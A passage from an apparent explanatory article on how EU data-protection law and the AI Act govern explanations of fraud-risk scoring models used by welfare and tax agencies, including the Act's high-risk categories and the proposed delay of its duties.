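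This favours explaining decisions over publishing the model, and confidential review over a flat refusal. A benefit agency could tell a claimant that repeated corrections to their income had raised their score, without giving the limit or the other weights. A gang could still collect explanations from many claims and piece together more of the model. The ruling also concerned a company's trade secrets, not fraud prevention. EU law lets governments restrict these rights to protect tax collection, social security or criminal investigations when this is necessary and proportionate. Agencies therefore have more room to refuse than a credit assessor.

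The EU's AI Act treats tax and welfare differently. AI systems are high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The Act's exception for detecting financial fraud applies to credit scoring, not to this category. It is less clear whether the category includes a model that only picks claims for a person to check. If it does, people significantly affected by a resulting decision can ask the agency to explain the system's role in it, unless other laws restrict that right. For tax, the Act's preamble says that systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax authorities shouldn't count as high-risk law enforcement tools. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for systems like the welfare ones until as late as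 December 2027.
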